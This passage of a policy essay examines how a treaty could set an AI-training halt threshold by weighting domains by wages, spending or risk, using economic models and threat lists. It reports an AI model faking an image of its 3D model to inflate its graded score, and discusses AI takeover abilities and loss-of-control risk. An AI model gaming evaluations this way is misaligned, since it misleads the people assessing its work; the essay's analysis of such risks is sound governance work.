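|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and information research scientists | 40,000 | $150,000 | $6 billion | 0.06% |
| Information security analysts | 180,000 | $128,000 | $23 billion | 0.2% |
| Life scientists | 350,000 | $100,000 | $35 billion | 0.3% |
| Office and administrative support | 18 million | $50,000 | $900 billion | 9% |
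| All occupations | 154 million | $68,000 | $10.5 trillion | 100% |

The first three occupations together account for about 0.6% of all wages, while office and administrative work accounts for about 14 times as much. Yet the skills of those three occupations matter most for building better AI, breaking into computer systems and understanding pathogens. All three are too small for GDPval's selection method, so none is among its 44 occupations.

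These weights depend on how the Bureau classifies jobs. Many people who build AI systems work as software developers, a group of about 1.7 million that earns a little over 2% of US wages. If the parties treated AI research as part of software development, its weight would rise about fortyfold, but almost all of the increase would come from people who don't work on AI research.

Measured by wages, the existing tests cover little of the economy. GDPval's 44 occupations earn about 29% of US wages, so an AI that passed the tests for all of them and nothing else would be well short of "most". Much of the remainder goes to physical work, which GDPval leaves out. Fortune paraphrased OpenAI's definition as most economically valuable *cognitive* tasks, but the Charter does not include the word "cognitive". Adding it would remove most physical work from the total, so the same 44 occupations would make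 up a much larger share.

### The case for economic weights

The parties can use wage weights without agreeing on a theory of intelligence. A delegation that wanted to change the weight of nursing or programming would have to challenge published statistics. Sarma and colleagues adopted a definition that is close to the Charter's and emphasises measurable task performance.

Economic weights also connect the threshold to work that people recognise. A government might dismiss a high score on puzzles as a laboratory result, but would find it harder to dismiss evidence that clients would accept AI's work on most of the projects they pay for.

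The available tests only partly meet this standard. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index to accompany real usefulness. But because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, Brand and Burnham would not take a high score as proof that AI could do a whole digital profession. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the GDPval instructions to less than half their length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. The Remote Labor Index leaves out work that involves talking to clients or being part of a team.

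To get closer to a real job, the research organisation Epoch AI gave AI systems work that its own staff do regularly, such as planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported that the best two models averaged 65% when graded by the standards Epoch applies to its staff. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found in November that none of six models met the standard for employees. One organisation's tasks can't represent an economy, but these results suggest that a threshold based on GDPval would trigger a halt before AI could replace most workers, even in the occupations GDPval covers.

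Realistic tests are also expensive to mark. The Center for AI Safety tried replacing its human judges with an AI judge. The AI judge gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, while the human judges had given it 6.3%. For one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of its 3D model, and an assessor could discover this only by opening the 3D model. Under a treaty, inspectors would need skilled people in every field on the list, and the parties would have to agree on who those people would be.

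### Is market value a property of minds?

Critics object that wages reflect market conditions rather than the ability a job requires. Pay depends on how many people can do the job, whether they need a licence, how well they bargain and what customers want. If a city doubled the number of taxi licences, drivers would probably earn less, although driving would be no easier. Under wage weighting, an AI system that could drive would then score lower even though its abilities had not changed.

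One reply is that a halt does not require measuring intelligence, which the Charter's definition never mentions. This reply is enough for parties who mainly fear mass unemployment, but not for those who fear engineered pandemics.

Mazeika and colleagues offer another reply, arguing that an AI able to do all current remote work, without narrow training for the test, would probably have many of the general cognitive skills that people have and could therefore learn new jobs as they appeared. On this view, success across paid work is evidence of general ability even though pay itself is not. The argument is convincing for scores near 100% but much weaker at 50%, because a system could reach that level through a limited number of large, well-paid occupations and still be unable to learn the rest.

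Neither reply accounts for AI's own effect on wages. If pay falls in occupations whose work AI can do, their weights fall too, and the score can drop even as AI improves.

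## What happens to wage-based weights as AI lowers prices?

If AI learns to translate contracts as well as a professional, at a hundredth of the price, companies will buy more translation, because documents they used to leave in the original language will be worth translating. Whether their total spending on translation rises depends on how much more they buy. They will spend less on human translators, because they will hire fewer of them and those who remain will have to compete with the AI on price.

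A treaty that weights domains by money could use either spending or wages. For translation, spending weights would include everything customers pay, including what goes to the company running the AI, while wage weights would include only what goes to people. If AI makes translation so useful that customers double their spending on it, its spending weight rises while its wage weight may fall to almost nothing.

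### The elasticity formula

Economists often model the change in spending with the elasticity of substitution, s, which describes how readily buyers switch towards whatever has become cheaper. If the price of translation falls by 1% compared with other things, buyers increase the amount they use, compared with other things, by about s%. Let aᵢ be domain i's share of spending at the start, when every price is set to 1, and let pᵢ be its price later. Its new share of spending is

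aᵢpᵢ^(1−s) ÷ (a₁p₁^(1−s) + a₂p₂^(1−s) + … + aₙpₙ^(1−s))

If s is below 1, buyers don't increase the quantity enough to make up for the lower price, so the domain's share of spending shrinks. The share stays the same if s is exactly 1 and grows if s is above 1.

Suppose desk work accounts for 60% of spending and everything else for 40%, and AI cuts the price of desk work a hundredfold while other prices stay the same. With s = 0.5, the term for desk work is 0.6 × 0.01^0.5 = 0.06, and its share of spending falls to 0.06 ÷ (0.06 + 0.4), or about 13%. With s = 1.5, the term grows to 6 and the share rises to about 94%. The table also shows wages, assuming that all spending went to workers before the price cut and that people now receive only a tenth of what customers spend on desk work.

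| Elasticity (s) | Desk work's share of spending | Desk work's share of wages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 60% | 13% |
| 1.5 | 94% | 60% |

If AI took over desk work completely, desk work's share of wages would be zero in every row. How much people still earn in a domain depends on how many of its tasks AI takes over. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models how automation affects public finances. In that model, when s is 1, labour's share of a sector's costs equals the share of tasks that machines have not taken over. A labour share of a tenth would therefore mean that AI did 90% of the tasks. At other values of s, labour's share also depends on wages and the cost of machines.

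Workers' pay can rise even as their share of income falls. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) models an economy in which AI competes with workers in general. In that model, more AI raises real wages if the elasticity of substitution between the two is below about 3 and reduces labour's share of income if it is above 1, so both happen between those values. Weights depend only on shares, so a domain's weight can fall even as its workers earn more.

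### Which way do shares move in practice?

Most of the evidence points to an elasticity below 1. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) set it at 0.3 for the tasks that make up US production. At that value, desk work in the example would fall from 60% of spending to about 6%. Their model treats tasks as "weak links", meaning that each one is essential, so even with an unlimited supply of some tasks, the scarcest of the others would limit output.

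Jones and Tonetti base the figure on studies of how easily firms replace workers with machines. A 2022 review of many such studies favoured an average of 0.3, and two other papers found 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these as upper limits for s, because firms can also move a task from people to machines, which makes people and machines look more interchangeable than the tasks are. But these studies do not directly measure how readily customers would replace nursing with legal advice. The value of s probably also depends on how finely the treaty divides work. If taxis become cheap, people will take fewer buses but will not eat less, so s is likely to be higher between two kinds of transport than between transport and food.

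Computers give a more direct test. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, and computers are in every office. Yet computers' share of US business income rose only from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the late-1990s boom, and Jones and Tonetti report that it has since fallen to 3.0%. Prices fell faster than use grew, as a low elasticity predicts.

Past automation may be a poor guide to AI, however. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) criticises Jones for assuming a fixed set of tasks that production will always need. The blogger expects weak links to matter much less, probably because of a different view of how general AI will be. Jones's fastest scenario has the economy growing 13% a year by 2040, while the blogger expects at least 30%.

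Farming shows how far a weight can fall. Around 40% of American workers were on farms in 1900, and fewer than 2% are now. According to Jones and Tonetti, farm productivity grew 3.3% a year from 1950 to 2021, compared with 1.2% for private business as a whole over roughly the same period. Food became cheap, but people did not eat several times as much. They also spent a smaller share of their income on food as they grew richer, an effect the formula leaves out because it accounts only for prices.

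An occupation can also lose its weight altogether. Until the middle of the twentieth century, observatories and aircraft laboratories employed rooms full of people, called "computers", to calculate by hand. Electronic machines then took over the work. The world now does vastly more arithmetic than in 1940, but a test that weighted arithmetic by the wages of people who do it for a living would give it almost no weight.

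Spending shifts towards the work that machines do badly. In the 1960s the economist William Baumol pointed out that a string quartet needs as many players and minutes as it did in Beethoven's day, while a factory worker produces far more. Musicians' pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere or they will find other jobs, so concerts become more expensive compared with manufactured goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. As AI makes some work cheaper, the same effect raises the weight of the work it can't yet do. In the example with s = 0.5, everything other than desk work rises from 40% of spending to 87%.

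Total spending on automated work can still rise because AI keeps automating new tasks. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) compares the effect of automating more tasks with the Baumol effect, in a model where machines improve by learning from data. When people can't easily substitute one task for another, the growing number of automated tasks outweighs the Baumol effect, and machines receive a rising share of income. A score based on spending might therefore keep rising with AI's abilities, but a wage-based score would not count this spending, because the money no longer goes to workers.

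### A score that stays at 30%

A proposal can weight jobs by money without specifying which year's figures to use. Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, suggested an "Economic Turing Test". An AI passes the test for a job if an employer, after trying it out for some weeks or months, would hire it without realising it is a machine. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) reports his threshold as passing for 50% of "money-weighted" jobs. The choice of year makes no difference on the day of the first test.

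The choice matters from the second test onwards. Suppose that each year AI passes tests on work that accounts for 30% of the wages people still earn, and that employers replace those workers before the next test. Suppose also that the parties halt training when the score exceeds 50%.

| Year | Wages left at the start | Wages in work AI passes that year | Score with current weights | Score with base-year weights |
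|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 30 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 70 | 21 | 30% | 51% |
| 3 | 49 | 14.7 | 30% | 66% |
| 4 | 34.3 | 10.3 | 30% | 76% |

Base-year weights come from the economy of one year, here the first, and stay fixed, while current weights come from the economy at the time of each test. The halt begins in year two with base-year weights but never begins with current weights, even after ten years, when AI can do 97% of the work that people were paid for at the start.

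A short formula shows what the current score is measuring. Let c be the share of base-year work that AI can do, and d the share in which it has already replaced people. If other wages stay the same, or all change in proportion, the current score is

(c − d) ÷ (1 − d)

The numerator is the work that AI could do but people still do, so the score measures how far AI's capability exceeds its adoption. If AI can do 40% of the work and has taken over 10%, the score is 33%. If it can later do 70% and has taken over 60%, the score falls to 25%, even though AI has become much more capable.

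The same arithmetic could end a halt. Suppose training stops when AI can do 60% of the work and has taken over 10%, which gives a score of 56%. Nobody trains a better system, but companies keep adopting the existing ones. Once AI has taken over 30% of the work, the score falls to 43% and the halt ends. A developer that wanted to avoid a halt would have a reason to get its systems into use as quickly as possible, while a government that protected jobs would make a halt come sooner.

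A capability does not become less dangerous when the pay for it falls. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that weak links slow AI's benefits but may speed up its risks, since someone could misuse an AI with superhuman programming skills to attack banks or a virology laboratory. If that AI also put most programmers out of work, programming would lose most of its wage-based weight.

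### Do the wages really disappear?

The example assumes that people lose their wages within a year, but it could take longer. Anthropic's economists, in scenarios running to 2030, separate the share of tasks that AI affects from how widely people use it. Where adoption is slow, people keep their wages for longer and the current score stays closer to the base-year score.

Some work might keep its wages for good. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) modelled an economy in which AI can do all economically valuable work but computing power is limited. Computing power goes first to the work that would otherwise hold back growth, and some of the rest may stay with people. According to Fortune (2026), he thinks machines may never take over a large part of what people do now, because growth may not depend on it. A current-wage score would be 100% in that economy, as any score is when AI can do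 everything. But the individual weights would mean something different, because wages would come to equal the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work, so a job that took more computing power to imitate would weigh more, however little it mattered.

In an earlier survey of research on automation, Restrepo found wide support for the idea that automation displaces workers from the tasks it takes over. Automation also lowers costs, which can raise demand for workers elsewhere. Its effect on a whole occupation is less predictable. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas thinks that the tasks within a job usually depend on each other. He draws on the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring theory, in which one badly done step can ruin the whole product. If AI does the other steps well, the step that a person still does becomes more valuable.

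Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar point in May 2026 when he said that if AI does 90% of a job, people will do the remaining 10%. *The Last Ten Per Cent*, by the economist Joshua Gans, gives the example of a lawyer who no longer has to review routine documents and can spend longer on strategy and on what the client wants. Lawyers' pay might well rise at this stage. If AI then learned to do the last tenth, the occupation would pass the test when its wages were highest. A score weighted by current wages would jump, then fall as clients stopped hiring lawyers, so whether a halt began could depend on whether the parties held a test before the score fell.

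There is still a case for using current weights. More than half of American workers were in farming in 1850, so under job weights fixed in that year, tractors and combine harvesters would have outperformed people at "most" work, though nobody would call a tractor generally intelligent. With current weights, ordinary mechanisation drops out of the score as the economy adjusts to it, and only a technology that could do most of what people *now* do would cross the line. But if AI did all remote work almost for free and people were paid only for work with their hands, its score would be close to zero, even though most people alive today would say it had crossed the line long before.

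### Fixing the weights in a base year

Base-year weights are the simplest fix, and forecasters already use them. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asked how long it would take AI to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to 100%, with tasks "weighted by 2020 economic value". He expected Baumol effects to shrink the share of GDP that goes to automated tasks, but his measure excludes this change because its weights are fixed.

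Davidson also separates what AI could do from what it has done. A task counts if companies could profitably hand it to AI within a year by making this a priority, and if there is enough computing power to replace everyone who does it. The computing power condition would need some thought in a treaty, because an AI that could do any job would score very low if its developer could run only a few thousand copies, even though it might be extremely dangerous.

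Aguilera Briones says forecasters commonly use a similar threshold: AI that could automate more than 90% of the economic roles of 2025, whether or not employers have adopted it. The fixed year stops the score from falling as jobs disappear. "Roles" could still mean either occupations or the people in them. Aguilera Briones also points out that OpenAI's Charter has no recorded rule for reinterpreting its range of occupations over time, and a treaty with fixed weights would need one.

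Base-year weights become less representative over time because they leave out work that did not exist in the base year. David Autor and colleagues estimated that about 60% of American workers in 2018 were in kinds of job that had not existed in 1940. Suppose AI can do 60% of the work of 2025, weighted by wages, but a quarter of all wages now go to new kinds of work. The base-year score would still be 60%, but AI could do 45% of all paid work if it can do none of the new work, and 70% if it can do all of it.

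How much new work to expect is uncertain. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) found that labour's share of income settled at about 40% if automation created no new tasks for people and about 60% if new tasks balanced those that people lost. The model takes the amount of new work as an assumption, so the result shows only how much labour's share depends on it. Autor's figure implies that new kinds of job added a little over 1% of employment a year. At that rate, a five-year treaty would miss about 5% of work, which is tolerable unless AI makes the economy change much faster.

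Jones and Tonetti handle new work differently in their model, by defining each task broadly enough that people have always done it. "Till the soil" covers work with a hoe, an ox-drawn plough or a satellite-guided tractor, so a new method does not create a new task. A treaty could list "care for the sick" or "settle disputes" in the same way, and most new jobs would fit one of its tasks. But nobody can test an AI on "settle disputes" without choosing particular tasks, and that choice would have to change as the work changed.

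Old jobs can also be hard to test. If employers have stopped hiring translators, inspectors may struggle to find professionals whose work they can compare with the AI's. The parties could avoid this by collecting tasks and human results in the base year and keeping them secret so that developers can't train on them.

### Chained weights and averages

Statisticians have faced the problem of outdated weights for more than a century, because a price index has to follow what people buy. A common solution is chaining, in which they measure each year's change with recent weights and then multiply the changes together. The US government has measured economic growth this way since 1996.

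For a halt, chaining would apply to the work that AI has not yet passed. Each year the parties would calculate the share of that work's wages in domains AI has newly passed, and reduce the remaining total by that share. In the example of 30% a year, the remaining total falls from 100% to 70%, then to 49%, so the chained score in year two is 51%, the same as with base-year weights. The score can't fall as wages disappear, and new kinds of work enter the calculation as they appear.

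But a chained score depends on how wages change between passes. Suppose domains A, B and C account for 30%, 30% and 40% of wages. When AI passes A, the score is 30% and the other 70% remains. If wages in B and C stay the same, B makes up three sevenths of the remaining wages, and passing it raises the score to 60%. If instead C's wage bill doubles before AI passes B, because C has become the bottleneck, B makes up only 30/110 of the remaining wages, and passing it raises the score to 49%. AI passes the same domains in the same order in both cases, but the halt begins only in the first. Baumol's cost disease makes the lower score more likely.

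Chaining also fails when wages collapse before AI meets the agreed standard. Many customers will accept a cheap translation that is slightly worse than a professional's. If translation's share of the remaining wages fell from 10% to 2% before AI met the standard, passing in translation would add only a fifth as much to the score. Base-year weights would still count translation in full. Chaining also requires the parties to agree on new wage statistics every year, and they could dispute them each time.

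Another option is to average old and new weights. Price statisticians do this because an index with old weights usually overstates the rise in the cost of living, as people switch away from whatever has become expensive, and an index with new weights usually understates it. An average of the two is usually closer to the true rise. The best-known version, the Fisher index, multiplies the two indexes and takes the square root.

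For a halt, there is no such true value between the two scores. With base-year weights the score measures what AI can do, and with current weights it measures how much of what AI can do employers have not yet put to use. An average of the two has no clear meaning, and the result depends on the kind of average. In year four of the example, the base-year score is 76% and the current score is 30%. The ordinary average is 53%, so the halt begins, but the Fisher average is 48%, which would delay the halt until year six. If the threshold were 95%, neither average would ever reach it, since the current score would stay at 30% even when AI could do almost everything.

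## How can domains be weighted by risk?

Risk weights avoid the problem of falling wages because they do not depend on wages. A domain's risk weight is the expected harm that AI would add by passing it, as a share of the expected harm added by all the domains on the list. Expected harm is the size of each possible disaster multiplied by its probability, summed over all the disasters.

### From a threat model to a weight

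The parties would set the weights by listing the threat models that worry them, working out which capabilities each one requires, judging which of those are limiting, and putting a number on each. AI companies already do everything except the last step when they plan safety tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, describes the usual method in its report *Frontier Capability Assessments*. Developers and outside experts write detailed scenarios of how an attack might unfold, then look for "bottlenecks", the missing skills that stop most people from carrying it out. For example, if the experts think beginners who try to make a biological weapon usually fail at laboratory work, the developers test whether an AI system can guide beginners through it.

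Most of the weight should go to capabilities that attackers need but lack. If they can already find the theory in textbooks, an AI that knows the theory adds little danger, while one that can coach them in the laboratory adds a lot. Sometimes attackers are held back by a lack of materials or equipment rather than skill. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI points out that building a nuclear weapon requires fissile material and specialised equipment as well as classified knowledge. Nuclear physics might therefore get a low weight, even though a nuclear attack would be a catastrophe.

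The table shows how the last step could work, using invented figures.

| Domain AI passes | Disaster | Yearly chance, before and after | Deaths | Added expected deaths a year | Risk weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biology | Engineered epidemic | 0.1% → 0.6% | 10 million | 50,000 | 50% |
| AI research | People lose control of AI systems | 0.01% → 0.04% | 100 million | 30,000 | 30% |
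| Hacking | Attack on power grids | 1% → 3% | 1 million | 20,000 | 20% |

A domain such as translation, which adds almost nothing to any of these disasters, would have a weight close to zero.

The weights are very sensitive to the worst case. Suppose one delegation believes that losing control of AI would kill all 8 billion people. With the same probabilities, the weight of AI research rises from 30% to 97%. Another delegation might distrust such large numbers and want to count all disasters with at least a million deaths equally. Only the added probabilities would then matter, so hacking would get 79% of the weight and AI research about 1%.

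Experiments can supply part of the risk calculation. In what the Frontier Model Forum calls a threat simulation, beginners attempt a harmless version of the steps in an attack, some with an AI system and some without, and researchers compare their success rates. This measures how much the system helps someone attempting an attack, but not how many people would attempt one or how many would die.

### Which capabilities belong on the list?

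The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early list in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, summarises the six "superpowers" he thought would matter most to an AI trying to take control of the world: strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research, making money and improving its own intelligence. An AI has a superpower only if it far exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation in that area, which is a much higher standard than passing a domain.

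Bostrom also thought that an AI could use one ability to gain others. For example, an AI that excelled at AI research could give itself social skills. In the discussion of the guide, one reader thought that this made intelligence improvement much more important than the other five. Another replied that a superhuman manipulator could persuade human researchers to improve it, and that an AI with enough money might persuade them with ordinary social skills. If abilities can substitute for each other, it is hard to decide how much weight each deserves.

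Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, defined a similar set of abilities by what they make possible. An AI has "advanced capability" if it outperforms the best humans at tasks that give significant power in today's world. His examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy. He worries about systems that also make plans and understand how gaining power would help them. The tasks that confer power can change with society and technology, so the parties to a treaty would have to review the list.

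Companies' lists are narrower, because they cover only capabilities that a company would respond to with safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds:

- helping people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon
- replacing the rare experts needed to develop new ones
- working in high-stakes settings with enough access and autonomy to carry out serious sabotage
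- automating research in fields such as AI, energy and weapons

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

Governments have named much the same dangers. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI covers four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework partly to comply with the code. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary agreement on 29 September 2026. The companies promised to monitor their models for risks that include "cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", in the wording of Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord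 on super intelligence* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves", and it sets no thresholds.

| Capability | Bostrom | Carlsmith | Anthropic | OpenAI | EU code | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological or chemical weapons | Part of technology research | Part of scientific research | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
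| Hacking | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI research | Yes | Part of scientific research | Yes | Yes | Part of loss of control | No |
| Persuasion | Yes | Yes | No | Dropped in 2025 | Yes | No |
| Strategy | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |

Company and government lists of high-risk domains agree most on biology and hacking and least on persuasion. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* tracked persuasion, but the 2025 version does not, and OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation under the EU code "exploratory". The agreement between companies and governments is weaker evidence than it looks, because they consult many of the same experts and borrow from each other's frameworks.

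The lists also address very different levels of harm. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons concerns events at least as bad as COVID-19. A list designed for smaller disasters would include capabilities that few governments would stop all frontier training to prevent.

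Few of the companies' thresholds use the standard assumed so far, that AI passes a domain by matching people at it. Anthropic's lower threshold for weapons depends on how much a system helps someone with an undergraduate science degree. A system could reach it while still being worse at biology than professionals. A treaty that weights domains by risk would therefore need, for some domains, a pass mark based on how much AI helps an attacker. Otherwise, the halt might begin after the danger had arrived.

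### Asking experts for the numbers

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent attempt to rank AI risks. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. For each of 24 risks, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people judged each one.

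The table gives the five risks with the highest average severity. The last column assumes that companies and governments take practical, cost-effective precautions.

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe | 95% confidence interval | Chance with precautions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
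| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

If the parties turned the severity scores into weights for these five risks, every weight would be about 20%, which is almost the same as equal weighting. Weights based on the chance of catastrophe would range from 14% for false information to 24% for dangerous capabilities. These differences are uncertain, because most of the confidence intervals overlap. The intervals also describe only the average answer. Saeri and colleagues found that individual experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe, the number that matters most for a risk weight.

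The experts' estimates may also be too high. Participants in forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%, although they used a stricter definition, such as 800 million deaths. If every estimate were too high by the same factor, the weights would not change, because they are shares of the total. But people who specialise in a risk may worry about it more than others do, and specialists in some risks may exaggerate more than specialists in others. When Saeri and colleagues asked all the experts to pick their three greatest concerns from the full list, overreliance on AI came eighth, although it was twentieth by severity.

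These results could not serve as domain weights in any case, because many of the 24 risks are not domains. "Competition between developers", for example, is not an ability that an AI could be tested on. "Dangerous capabilities" combines eight abilities, including deception, hacking, persuasion and AI development. It also overlaps with "weapons and cyberattacks", so adding the two together would double-count an AI that helped to make a biological weapon.

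Another 2025 survey, by the Forecasting Research Institute, came closer to measuring a risk weight. It asked biosecurity experts to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, and how that chance would change if AI reached certain abilities. The median estimate rose from about 0.3% to 1.5% if AI could match a team of top virologists at solving laboratory problems. With safeguards such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, it fell to about 0.4%. The weight of virology would therefore depend on precautions outside the treaty, and a country could lower it by regulating DNA suppliers.

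### Why a weighted sum can misstate the danger

Even if the parties agreed on the weights, adding them up could start the halt too late or too early. Suppose a list contains biology, hacking, persuasion and AI research at 25% each, and the halt begins above 50%. An AI that is superior to humans only in biology scores 25%, so training continues, although someone might be able to cause a pandemic with biology alone. Now suppose the parties fear an AI takeover that would require all four abilities. An AI that is superior to humans in three of them scores 75%, so the halt begins even though the AI still lacks an ability it would need. Lowering the threshold below 25% would halt training in the first case, but it would make the halt begin even earlier in the second.

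This happens because the same weights can describe opposite situations. Whether any one of the four abilities is enough for a catastrophe or all four are required, there is no reason to treat them differently, so each gets 25%. But in the first situation AI adds all the danger when it passes its first domain, and in the second it adds none until it passes the fourth. The harm a domain adds depends on which others AI has already passed, and a fixed weight can only be an average of these cases.

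Parties could use a list of capabilities instead of a weighted sum. The halt would begin when AI reaches any one of them (an any-of rule) or only when it reaches all of them (an all-of rule). A weighted sum can give the same results as either rule. If four domains each have a weight of 25%, a threshold of 20% works as an any-of rule and a threshold of 90% as an all-of rule.

But no choice of weights can represent a mixture of the two. Suppose catastrophe requires either biology and persuasion together or hacking and AI research together, and no other pair is dangerous. Each dangerous pair must score above the threshold T, so the four weights must total more than 2T. The harmless pairs, biology with hacking and persuasion with AI research, must each score T or less, so the four weights must also total no more than 2T. These requirements contradict each other. The parties could instead write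 a rule that the halt begins when AI has passed every limiting domain for at least one route.

Company frameworks resemble any-of rules. The Frontier Model Forum describes safety assessments as checking whether a model has "any of the prespecified capabilities". But the consequences are much milder than a halt and differ between capabilities. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online analysis of the 2025 version, a high level of biological capability leads to tighter security and safeguards against misuse. A high level of hacking ability probably also leads to safeguards against misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, when the company itself uses the system widely.

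The choice between the rules depends partly on whether the parties fear a needless halt more than a missed one. Suppose a list has five capabilities and each test gives the wrong result 5% of the time, independently of the others. If AI has none of the capabilities, an any-of rule has a 23% chance of starting a halt. If AI has all five, an all-of rule has a 23% chance of failing to start one. Companies' caution would make false alarms more common under an any-of rule. For example, OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out, without direct evidence that the model had crossed it.

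A rule that applies only to systems with every listed ability is also easier to evade. A developer could keep training by leaving its system weak in one of them, such as persuasion. That weakness might not prevent a disaster, because a persuasive person could supply the missing ability.

### Objections and replies

Risk weights rest on judgements that nobody can check in advance, since no records show how often AI causes epidemics. Supporters can reply that the alternatives also involve judgements about danger, only less visibly. If the purpose of a halt is to prevent catastrophe, equal weighting implies that every domain is equally dangerous, and wage weighting implies that office administration is about 150 times as dangerous as computer research. A rough estimate of risk may be more useful for that purpose than an exact measure of something else, such as wages.

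An any-of rule requires fewer judgements, because the parties need to agree only that each listed capability is dangerous enough to justify a halt. Agreeing on that is still difficult. Carlsmith knew of no capability threshold that was both necessary and sufficient for danger, and he doubted that one exists. His own condition is deliberately broad and includes some systems that might pose little threat by themselves, so a halt based on it would sometimes begin too early.

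Whoever controls the list may also revise it when it becomes inconvenient. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects that if a company's model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, the company would change the threshold or find a way around it. He also expects companies to take precautions with a model that falls just short of a threshold but is clearly dangerous. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. Frequent revision can be sensible when knowledge is changing quickly, but a treaty would need to specify who may revise the list and whether they may do so while a test is pending.

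Another objection is that risk weighting gives no weight to dangers nobody has thought of. In the same review, thezvi criticises Anthropic for acting as if ruling out eight listed ways a misaligned AI could cause harm made other dangers unlikely too. He argues that this would be good evidence about unexpected dangers only if Anthropic had not specifically prepared for those eight. He also finds it odd that Anthropic leaves hacking out of its main threat models, though he understands the argument that hacking alone is not catastrophic enough.

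Some known dangers get no weight either, because of how companies choose what to track. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* requires a risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. A slow change that people could reverse might not qualify, however large. The gradual concentration of power could be excluded this way, although the experts in the Delphi study gave it an 18% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years.

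The parties could partly protect themselves against dangers missing from their list by reserving some weight, say 20%, for general ability. The Frontier Model Forum recommends comparing models on tests of general skills, such as mathematical reasoning, because the results tend to track performance in specialised fields. A system with unusually broad abilities would then score higher even if it had reached few of the listed dangers. The size of the reserve would be a guess, though, because it would represent the likelihood of dangers that nobody can describe. OpenAI's beta framework instead had a separate process for identifying "unknown unknowns". That helps a company update its list, but it doesn't help treaty parties decide whether to halt today.

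A final objection is that risk weighting no longer tests generality. It produces a list of dangerous capabilities, so a narrow system that could only design pathogens might trigger the halt. Supporters can accept this, since they worry about breadth only insofar as it makes AI more dangerous. Carlsmith similarly thinks that AI could threaten to disempower humanity without meeting the usual definitions of AGI.

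But if the danger comes from one ability, it is less clear why the parties should stop all frontier training. They could restrict that ability instead, by removing certain material from the training data or limiting who can use the system. Anthropic and OpenAI already use safeguards of this kind for biology, partly because the same knowledge can help to develop medicines. The ability to do AI research is harder to restrict because it depends on programming and reasoning skills that developers want in every model. Anthropic also warns that automating this research could make all the other threats it lists develop very quickly, so the case for a general halt is stronger for AI research than for the other listed capabilities.

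## When do the three weightings disagree about whether the line is crossed?

Equal, wage and risk weights can put the same AI system on opposite sides of the line. Suppose, for example, that the parties to a halt have agreed on six domains and are choosing between these three weightings.

| Domain | Equal weight | Wage weight | Risk weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research and software | 16.7% | 10% | 30% |
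| Cybersecurity | 16.7% | 2% | 25% |
| Life science | 16.7% | 3% | 25% |
| Persuasion and strategy | 16.7% | 15% | 15% |
| Office and professional work | 16.7% | 45% | 5% |
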